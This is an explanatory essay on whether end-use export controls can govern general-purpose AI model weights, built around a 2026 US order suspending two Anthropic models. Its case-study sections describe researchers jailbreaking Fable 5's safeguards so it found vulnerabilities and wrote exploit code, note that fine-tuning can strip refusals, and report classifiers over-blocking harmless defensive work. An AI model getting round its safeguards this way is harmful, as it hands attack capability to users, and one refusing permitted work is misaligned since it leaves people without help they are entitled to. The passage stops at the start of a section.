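# Could end-use catch-all export controls govern general-purpose model weights?

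## How end-use export controls work and what model weights are

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence (an "authorisation" in EU law) before sending certain things abroad, mostly weapons and dual-use items. Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, some chemicals and some encryption software. Most trade needs no licence. Governments require one either because an item is on a published list or because of what a particular customer wants it for. Lawyers call rules based on the customer's purpose end-use controls. They also call them catch-all controls because they cover items that are on no list.

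Governments wrote the catch-alls with pumps, valves and aircraft parts in mind. The question of whether the same rules could govern transfers of general-purpose AI models, which developers build for many tasks rather than one declared use, is much newer. Kolja Brockmann, who studies export controls at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote in 2026 that the question of when export controls apply to AI models might have sounded foreign ten years earlier but had since become central.

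### Who needs a licence and who grants it

The exporter is responsible for getting a licence. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the exporter of physical goods is normally whoever holds the contract with the foreign customer and has the power to send the goods out of the EU. For software and technology, it is anyone who decides to transmit them electronically out of the EU or make them available electronically to people outside it. *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, lists researchers among the possible exporters.

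The EU makes the rules, but its member states grant the licences, so a German firm applies to a German agency. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user for up to two years. A global licence can cover several users and countries, and general authorisations give every exporter standing permission to ship certain items to friendly countries such as Japan, Canada and the United States. Applicants must name the end-user, the country and the intended use, and keep records for five years.

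In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, handles this licensing. American rules reach unusually far. *EAR Part 744*, a slide deck by BIS officials Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, notes that catch-alls may apply to US-made items already abroad, to foreign products with enough controlled American content, and to US citizens' work for foreign weapons programmes even when no American item is transferred.

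### Lists and the gap they leave

A control list names items by their technical properties. The EU's list is Annex I of the regulation, which has ten categories, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, and aerospace and propulsion. The US equivalent is the Commerce Control List. An item that meets a description on the list is a listed item and needs a licence whoever the buyer is, unless an exemption applies, which under US rules often depends on the destination country. This is convenient for exporters, who can check a data sheet against a published threshold without knowing the customer's intentions.

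The drawback of control lists is that somebody has to think of an item first, and then other governments have to agree. As an example of the pace, the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the list the European Commission published on 14 November 2025 put into EU law what the international export control regimes had decided in 2024, along with some items on which those regimes could not reach unanimity. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in 2024 that lists have trouble covering everything relevant where technology moves quickly, and that a product just short of a technical threshold may still do the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

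Weapons programmes exploited this gap before regulators closed it, and Iraq is the best-known case. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that Iraq's nuclear, chemical and missile programmes had bought a good deal of ordinary industrial equipment from Western firms, some of it on no control list. The United States introduced catch-all rules at the start of the 1990s, and the European Community included one in its first common dual-use regulation in December 1994. These rules were meant to let a licensing office stop a shipment of ordinary goods because of where it was going.

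Tongele and colleagues define a catch-all as a licence requirement for certain end users or end uses when the item's classification and destination would not otherwise require one.

### The two triggers

A notice from the authorities is one way to trigger a catch-all control, whatever the exporter believes about the customer. Under Article 4 of the European Union's regulation, an unlisted item needs a licence once the national authority has told the exporter that the item is or may be intended, wholly or in part, for a prohibited use. The American equivalent is an "is informed" notice, a letter telling a named company that a specified export now needs a licence.

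The other trigger is the exporter's own knowledge, which the EU and US treat differently. In the EU, an exporter who is aware of a prohibited use must report it to the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. In the US, that knowledge is enough to require a licence. For example, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* bars anyone from exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know it will be used to design, produce, stockpile or maintain such weapons. None of the usual licence exceptions apply.

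The UK government's *Military end-use controls*, guidance last revised in May 2026, gives the example of a British firm asked to supply commercial aircraft spare parts to a customer in a country under an arms embargo. The parts are not on any control list, and the firm could send them to a civil airline without a licence. But the firm is aware that the customer wants them to repair a military aircraft, so it must contact the Export Control Joint Unit, which will advise whether it needs a licence. If the firm instead believed the customer's claim that the parts were for a cargo carrier, while the government had intelligence that the air force was the real buyer, only a government notice to the firm could stop the shipment. After the firm received the notice, attempting to export the parts without a licence would be a criminal offence.

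An authority can also send a notice on weaker evidence than the exporter's own duty requires. An EU authority can act if items "are or may be" intended for a prohibited use, whereas the exporter must report only when it is aware that they *are* so intended. Similarly, under eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, from the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, the exporter must "know" that the item will be used directly or indirectly in a listed nuclear activity for the restriction to apply without a notice, while BIS can send a notice if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to it. The standards differ because a government may have much more information than an exporter, who sees an order form.

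EU member states may also lower the threshold for exporters by passing national laws that require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. In Britain, suspicion is enough for weapons of mass destruction, under the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*. That guidance lists the warning signs: a customer who is evasive about the final destination, gives an unconvincing reason for wanting the goods, turns down routine installation and training, or orders a higher performance than the stated use requires. Each of these signs depends on a particular customer placing a particular order.

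Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can issue a specific US notice. It may be oral at first, with a written version to follow within two working days. It can cover a single shipment or all exports of specified items to a certain end-user. If a notice arrives while the goods are in transit, BIS requires the exporter to stop and apply for a licence. An exporter who knows of a prohibited use needs a licence even if BIS has not sent a notice.

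BIS can also notify everyone at once by publishing names. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations and people that US agencies reasonably believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry has its own licence requirement. Checking whether a recipient is on the list is much easier for an exporter than working out what the recipient will do with an item.

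### The main catch-alls

Catch-all controls on military end-uses vary more between jurisdictions than those on weapons of mass destruction, which are much alike everywhere. The EU's definition of a military end-use covers three fairly specific activities: building an item into listed military equipment; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment; and using unfinished products in a plant that makes it. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* goes further, covering any item that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of military items. It also covers exports to certain users, including armed forces, national police and government intelligence organisations, whatever the stated use.

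The American rule also covers a narrower range of items for some countries. For Belarus and Russia, it covers every item subject to the EAR. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, an exporter's knowledge triggers it only for the few dozen classifications listed in a supplement to the rule, such as certain electronics, lasers and machine tools. BIS can extend the rule to any other item, but only by giving notice.

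Britain inherited a military end-use control close to the EU's and has added one based on the end user. Under Article 12A of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008), the government can require a licence for unlisted goods, software or technology that are, or may be, intended for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, or for anyone who buys or does research on their behalf. The requirement applies only if the government gives notice. As of May 2026, 17 destinations were embargoed, including China.

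| Rule | Prohibited use or user | Destinations | Trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4, weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles able to carry them | Any outside the EU | Notice; awareness brings a duty to report; member states may add suspicion | European Union |
| EU Article 4, military | Making, maintaining or building into listed military items | Countries under an arms embargo | Same | European Union |
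| EU Article 4, illegal exports | Parts for military items that left a member state without a valid licence | Any outside the EU | Same | European Union |
| EU Article 5 | Cyber-surveillance items for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law | Any outside the EU | Same, with awareness resting on the exporter's due diligence | European Union |
| US § 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, unsafeguarded nuclear activities, some fuel-cycle work | All but 22 exempt countries | Knowledge or notice | eCFR; Tongele and colleagues |
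| US § 744.3 | Missiles and drones | Worldwide if they deliver weapons of mass destruction; 22 named countries and territories if range is 300 km or more | Knowledge or notice | Tongele and colleagues |
| US § 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide | Knowledge or notice | BIS |
| US § 744.21 | Military end uses and end users | Belarus and Russia (all items); Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela (items in a supplement) | Knowledge or notice; a notice can cover any item | BIS |
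| US § 744.22 | Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Ten countries, including China, Iran and Russia | Knowledge or notice | Tongele and colleagues |
| UK, weapons of mass destruction | Any part of a programme for such weapons or their delivery | Any outside the UK (from Northern Ireland, outside the EU) | Knowledge, suspicion or notice | UK government |
| UK, military | Making, maintaining or building into listed military items | 17 embargoed destinations | Awareness or notice | UK government |
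| UK, enhanced military | Use by armed forces, police or security services, or those acting for them | 17 embargoed destinations | Notice only | UK government |

Article 5 of the EU regulation covers only products "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through their data, and whether it applies then depends on what the buyer will do with them. The other rules apply to unlisted items of any type, except for the American supplement for China and the four countries treated like it. Britain has since added another catch-all, which came into force on 13 May 2026, according to *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Akin. It applies when the government tells an exporter that goods bound for a third country may end up in a sanctioned one.

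A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves, but for some destinations it comes close to a ban. BIS reviews applications for Chinese military end users with a presumption of denial, and applications for Russian ones with a policy of denial, except for basic food and medicine. It reviews applications involving chemical and biological weapons case by case, and denies them if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons.

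### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a long calculation. The program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks one fragment, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the predictions more accurate. Brockmann describes the result as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model".

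Training produces a file of weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 50 gigabytes with coarser rounding, and fits on a memory stick. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the plan of the layers, which takes up far less space) and enough computing power can run a copy that works as well as the original. They can also train it further on their own examples. This fine-tuning can improve the model at a particular task, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons.

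A weights file has no separate sections for subjects such as chemistry or Portuguese. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, and the same numbers are used for both translation and programming. This makes weights hard for an exporter to describe. Brockmann notes that a model might be controlled as software or as technology, which export law defines as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. How well the legal tests fit a general-purpose model is a bigger question than which category applies.

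### How a model's ability crosses a border

Export law covers intangible transfers as well as physical goods. An intangible transfer is an export of software or technology by electronic transmission, download, remote access or spoken explanation. The EU definition of an export expressly includes email, fax, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union, and describing technology over the telephone. British officials give the example of a UK academic who exchanges research on civil vehicles with a colleague in an embargoed country who also works on military applications. Nothing goes through customs, but the government could give notice that the exchange needs a licence. Brockmann observes that intangible transfers are much less visible to the authorities than freight, so enforcement has to rely on audits and digital forensics.

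Under American rules, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. BIS's *Export* (2016), the EAR's definition of the term, treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen when, for example, an engineer on a work visa in California gets access to controlled technology. The rule covers source code (the form in which people write programs) but not object code (the form in which machines run them). According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, and typical licence holders include universities and high-technology research institutions. The EU has no rule this broad, but its technical assistance rules cover help that an EU resident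 gives to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the Union, if the help relates to listed items and a prohibited use.

The most familiar way for an AI model to cross a border is a private transfer of its weights. A developer sends the file to a foreign customer that wants to run the model on its own machines, to a subsidiary, or to a cloud company with a data centre abroad. As in an ordinary sale of equipment, there is a sender, a named recipient and usually a contract, so the sender can ask about the intended use and an authority can write to the sender before the file goes. Afterwards the sender has little control, because the recipient can copy the weights, retrain them or pass them on. Unlike a machine tool, the weights can be passed on without anything going missing from the recipient's premises.

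In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights online, where anyone in any country can download them. The developer seldom learns who downloaded them or why, and cannot recall the copies. Export controls mostly exclude information and software that is already freely available. How far this exclusion extends to published weights matters because many capable models are open-weight.

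An application programming interface (API) lets a user's program send prompts to a model on the provider's servers and receive outputs. The weights stay on those servers, and only the prompts and outputs cross the border. The provider can see each request, refuse it, or close the account, which is more control than a seller has over a pump after shipping it. Lawyers disagree about whether any of this is an export. A company can also combine API access with a private transfer. For example, an American company may copy its weights to servers in Frankfurt so that European customers get faster replies. The weights then move abroad within the firm, while customers still have only API access.

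API access can still transfer some of a model's capabilities abroad, because a user can collect many of its outputs and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the user holds its weights and no longer needs the provider.

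## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The United States has used a catch-all control against general-purpose AI models once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" notice that imposed a licence requirement on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours no customer anywhere could use either one. Lawyers knew of no precedent, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

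### The models and their safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software with AI. Fable 5 had many more and went on general sale. Anthropic split the release because of the risk of hacking, as it describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

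Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It also used classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block an answer when it looks like help with an attack. Classifiers can miss dangerous requests as well as block harmless ones, so Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless.

A "jailbreak" is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A minor one gets the user an answer that was probably harmless anyway, while the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected people to find some jailbreaks, because no developer can yet prevent them all.

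The government knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but that claim comes only from Anthropic's side. The Miami Herald ran the story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

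Anthropic and the US government were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The department did not publish it, but reporters from two news agencies saw copies.

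Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Reuters reported that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by lawyers who represented a customer that later sued over the order.

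Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, part of the US catch-all for military-intelligence uses and users in ten countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Under this notice provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for "specific exports" of any item because of an "unacceptable risk" that it will be put or diverted to such use. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

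The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The first ground does not fit the requirement well. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in ten countries, but the letter covered everyone who was not American, in every country and for every purpose. A Canadian hospital seeking help with billing software needed the same licence as a ministry in Beijing. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they found no precedent for using these grounds to require a worldwide licence regardless of end use.

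The order's breadth is partly defensible. An intelligence service that wants an American model is unlikely to sign up under its own name, and it could easily open an account from Canada. Section 744.22 extends to some military-intelligence users outside their home countries, and the word "diversion" covers goods that reach them through somebody else. But the same reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything sold online, and the list of ten countries would then no longer limit the rule.

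The emerging-technology ground fits a worldwide requirement better because it concerns the technology, not the buyer. For the same reason, it isn't an end-use control, and Congress required a slower procedure for it, with consultation between agencies and public notice. By citing both grounds, Lutnick combined the speed of an end-use notice with the reach of a technology control. Whether he had any power over the models is also disputed, because nearly all of Anthropic's customers used them through its servers and never held the weights.

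### The shutdown

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. A catch-all normally leaves domestic sales alone, but here Americans lost access to a product three days after its release because of a rule about foreigners.

The US government had good reason to help some of those who lost access. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials by video over the weekend and at the Commerce Department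 on Monday.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Neither side disputes this, but they disagree about how much it mattered.

Anthropic said that the researchers' results mattered very little. Its first statement, on 12 June, described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. Its 30 June account mentioned the code and reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It also said that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.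 The company concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked out of caution.

The administration put more weight on how Anthropic reacted. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Officials said much less about the technical question. Anthropic said on 12 June that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence.

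Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, explained the order slightly more fully to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). A member asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

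Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. But its comparison is specific, and other laboratories can repeat it. If the comparison is right, the bypass gave a Chinese military-intelligence unit only what it could already get from a Chinese model.

The government could have made a better argument than the one about the bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who found a much broader jailbreak would have the abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. On that view, Amazon's report was a warning about the safeguards, and the particular vulnerabilities hardly mattered. Kessler's remark about spreading the model fits this argument, though he did not make it.

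### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked him to list every legal authority behind the order and say whether the department had followed the consultation and notice procedure for emerging technologies. They also asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, the technical evaluations, and the names of the bodies that took part in them.

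The members asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order, what the company would have to do to get it lifted, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement with less outside review than a single application under that requirement would receive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration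 was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies rather than in rules that apply to everyone.

A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the judge to vacate the order, and said it would also seek an injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

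Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The judge had not ruled, so the case left the legality of the order undecided.

### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he sent Anthropic another letter, which Axios described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list "at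 any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That sequence makes sense for a control based on recipients, though it would be odd if the concern was what the model could do. Mythos 5 had a short list of users, and officials could consider each of them, much as a licensing office considers the buyer of a machine tool. They could not do that with the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, so they had to judge the product's safeguards instead, which is closer to safety regulation than to export control.

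The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick posted on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His letter that day recorded the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for deciding whether either condition had been met.

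Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to any model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It would also report significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

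It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. The bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right.

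Anthropic did not concede that the bypass was dangerous or that the order was justified. It had said on 12 June that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The settlement has little to do with military intelligence, which was the reason for the end-use notice. Apart from the promise to report malicious activity, the commitments concern testing, safeguards and cooperation. None of them requires Anthropic to find out who its foreign users are or what they want the model for.

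Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, *Fortune*). Mythos 5 returned to fewer users, and although the government had lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with it over which other American and foreign partners should get access.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

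On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of "trusted partners". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, was limiting the preview at the government's request, and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI described a request, not an order, so here the government delayed a release without invoking the catch-all.

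The request fitted a scheme that President Trump had set up a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also required them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together.

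Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of them. The Center for American Progress called this a stark contradiction, and as a matter of policy it is hard to disagree. The two can be legally compatible, however, because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on those powers.

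The episode also put pressure on developers to join the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. When a member of the House committee raised a similar problem, Kessler answered that developers who stay outside the scheme now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

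Officials finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Axios quoted a lobbyist as saying that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. It therefore mainly affects American companies that do not release their weights.

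Outsiders have learned little more. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. In early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

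## Three views on whether end-use controls can govern weights

Lawyers, officials and think tanks are still arguing about whether catch-all controls can govern AI models, because no court ruled on the June order and the White House has kept the framework that followed it secret. Some officials and export lawyers think the existing powers are enough. Several legal scholars and arms-control researchers think those powers suit certain transfers, but that the rest require guidance or new law. A number of think tanks and former officials think export control is the wrong tool. These groups are loose, and some people in them accept part of their opponents' case.

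Most of them wrote in the weeks after the order, which mainly affected customers who used the models through an API. Much of what they say about "models" is therefore about access to a running system and does not always apply to a file of weights.

### The existing powers are enough

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), Dilyn Loveless, an export-control attorney at the Centre Law Group, offers one of the few published defences of the June order. Loveless notes that export controls covered software and intangible technology long before AI, and regards a frontier model as a typical dual-use item. If officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious move is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. On this reading, the June order was the system "working as designed". Loveless calls the government's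 case persuasive but ends by asking where precaution turns into overreach.

Siwen Cremean (2026) argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the Export Control Reform Act is broad enough to authorise controls on commercial AI, and warns that adversaries can use American AI to strengthen their own armies and economies. Lutnick cited the same act in his letter to Anthropic.

With a catch-all, officials also don't have to define a dangerous model in advance by choosing a benchmark score or an amount of training computation that will be outdated a year later. Bromley and Maletta's complaint about thresholds supports the catch-all on this point.

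The American attempt to control weights through a list entry also supports this view. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the control list. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in an interview with Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that officials had spent a year discussing it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and completed the rescission in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced the rule. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, took effect the evening he sent it.

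Speed matters most if the damage is permanent. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist who works on AI, explained this argument better than the administration did, though he described it without endorsing it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when to control a model. Under a capability-based approach, officials consider only whether the model has a sensitive ability. Under an incremental-risk approach, they consider whether the model lets an adversary do much more than it already could with other tools. The case for the capability-based approach is that nobody can "un-export" an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late. Hoefer adds that this approach is easier to administer because officials don't need an up-to-date picture of every rival model.

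This argument is stronger for weights, which nobody can recall, than for the hosted models that prompted the order, where Anthropic could close a suspicious account.

The administration's supporters relied more on the facts of the case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports the defence given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The White House likewise described the bans as "a last resort", according to CEPA (2026), a think tank on transatlantic affairs. Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. But if Sacks is right,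 the catch-all did what supporters want it to do, which is to give officials a way to intervene when a developer will not act on a warning.

Officials can also loosen a notice as fast as they impose it. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Supporters can fairly say that the controls were aimed at use, because officials lifted the requirement first for named users of Mythos 5 and then for everyone, as they became more confident about who would have the model and what it would do for them.

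Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, treats this discretion as an advantage. When a Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported. He also wants the threat of enforcement to be credible. In his written statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he complained that too many companies used to see export controls as a cost of doing business, and said the bureau's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

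However, he told the committee that the order was a step towards objective standards for frontier models across the government, and he did not defend private letters as a permanent system. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

McGuire called export controls "a powerful, useful tool" for getting technology to the people a government wants to have it and keeping it from others. But he thought the June order was chaotic, and said companies needed to know beforehand what the government would allow at home and abroad. He sympathized with officials because such rules take time to write. He gave that as a reason to keep a long lead over China, since a country that is well ahead has time to think. He also said that if the government would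 not let foreigners use Mythos with safeguards through a server, he did not see how it could ever let an American company publish a model as capable. Barring publication would be a much larger step than the one Commerce took, and nobody in the administration has publicly taken it.

### They can govern some transfers

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but he separates three things that officials might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. Export law covers them to very different degrees.

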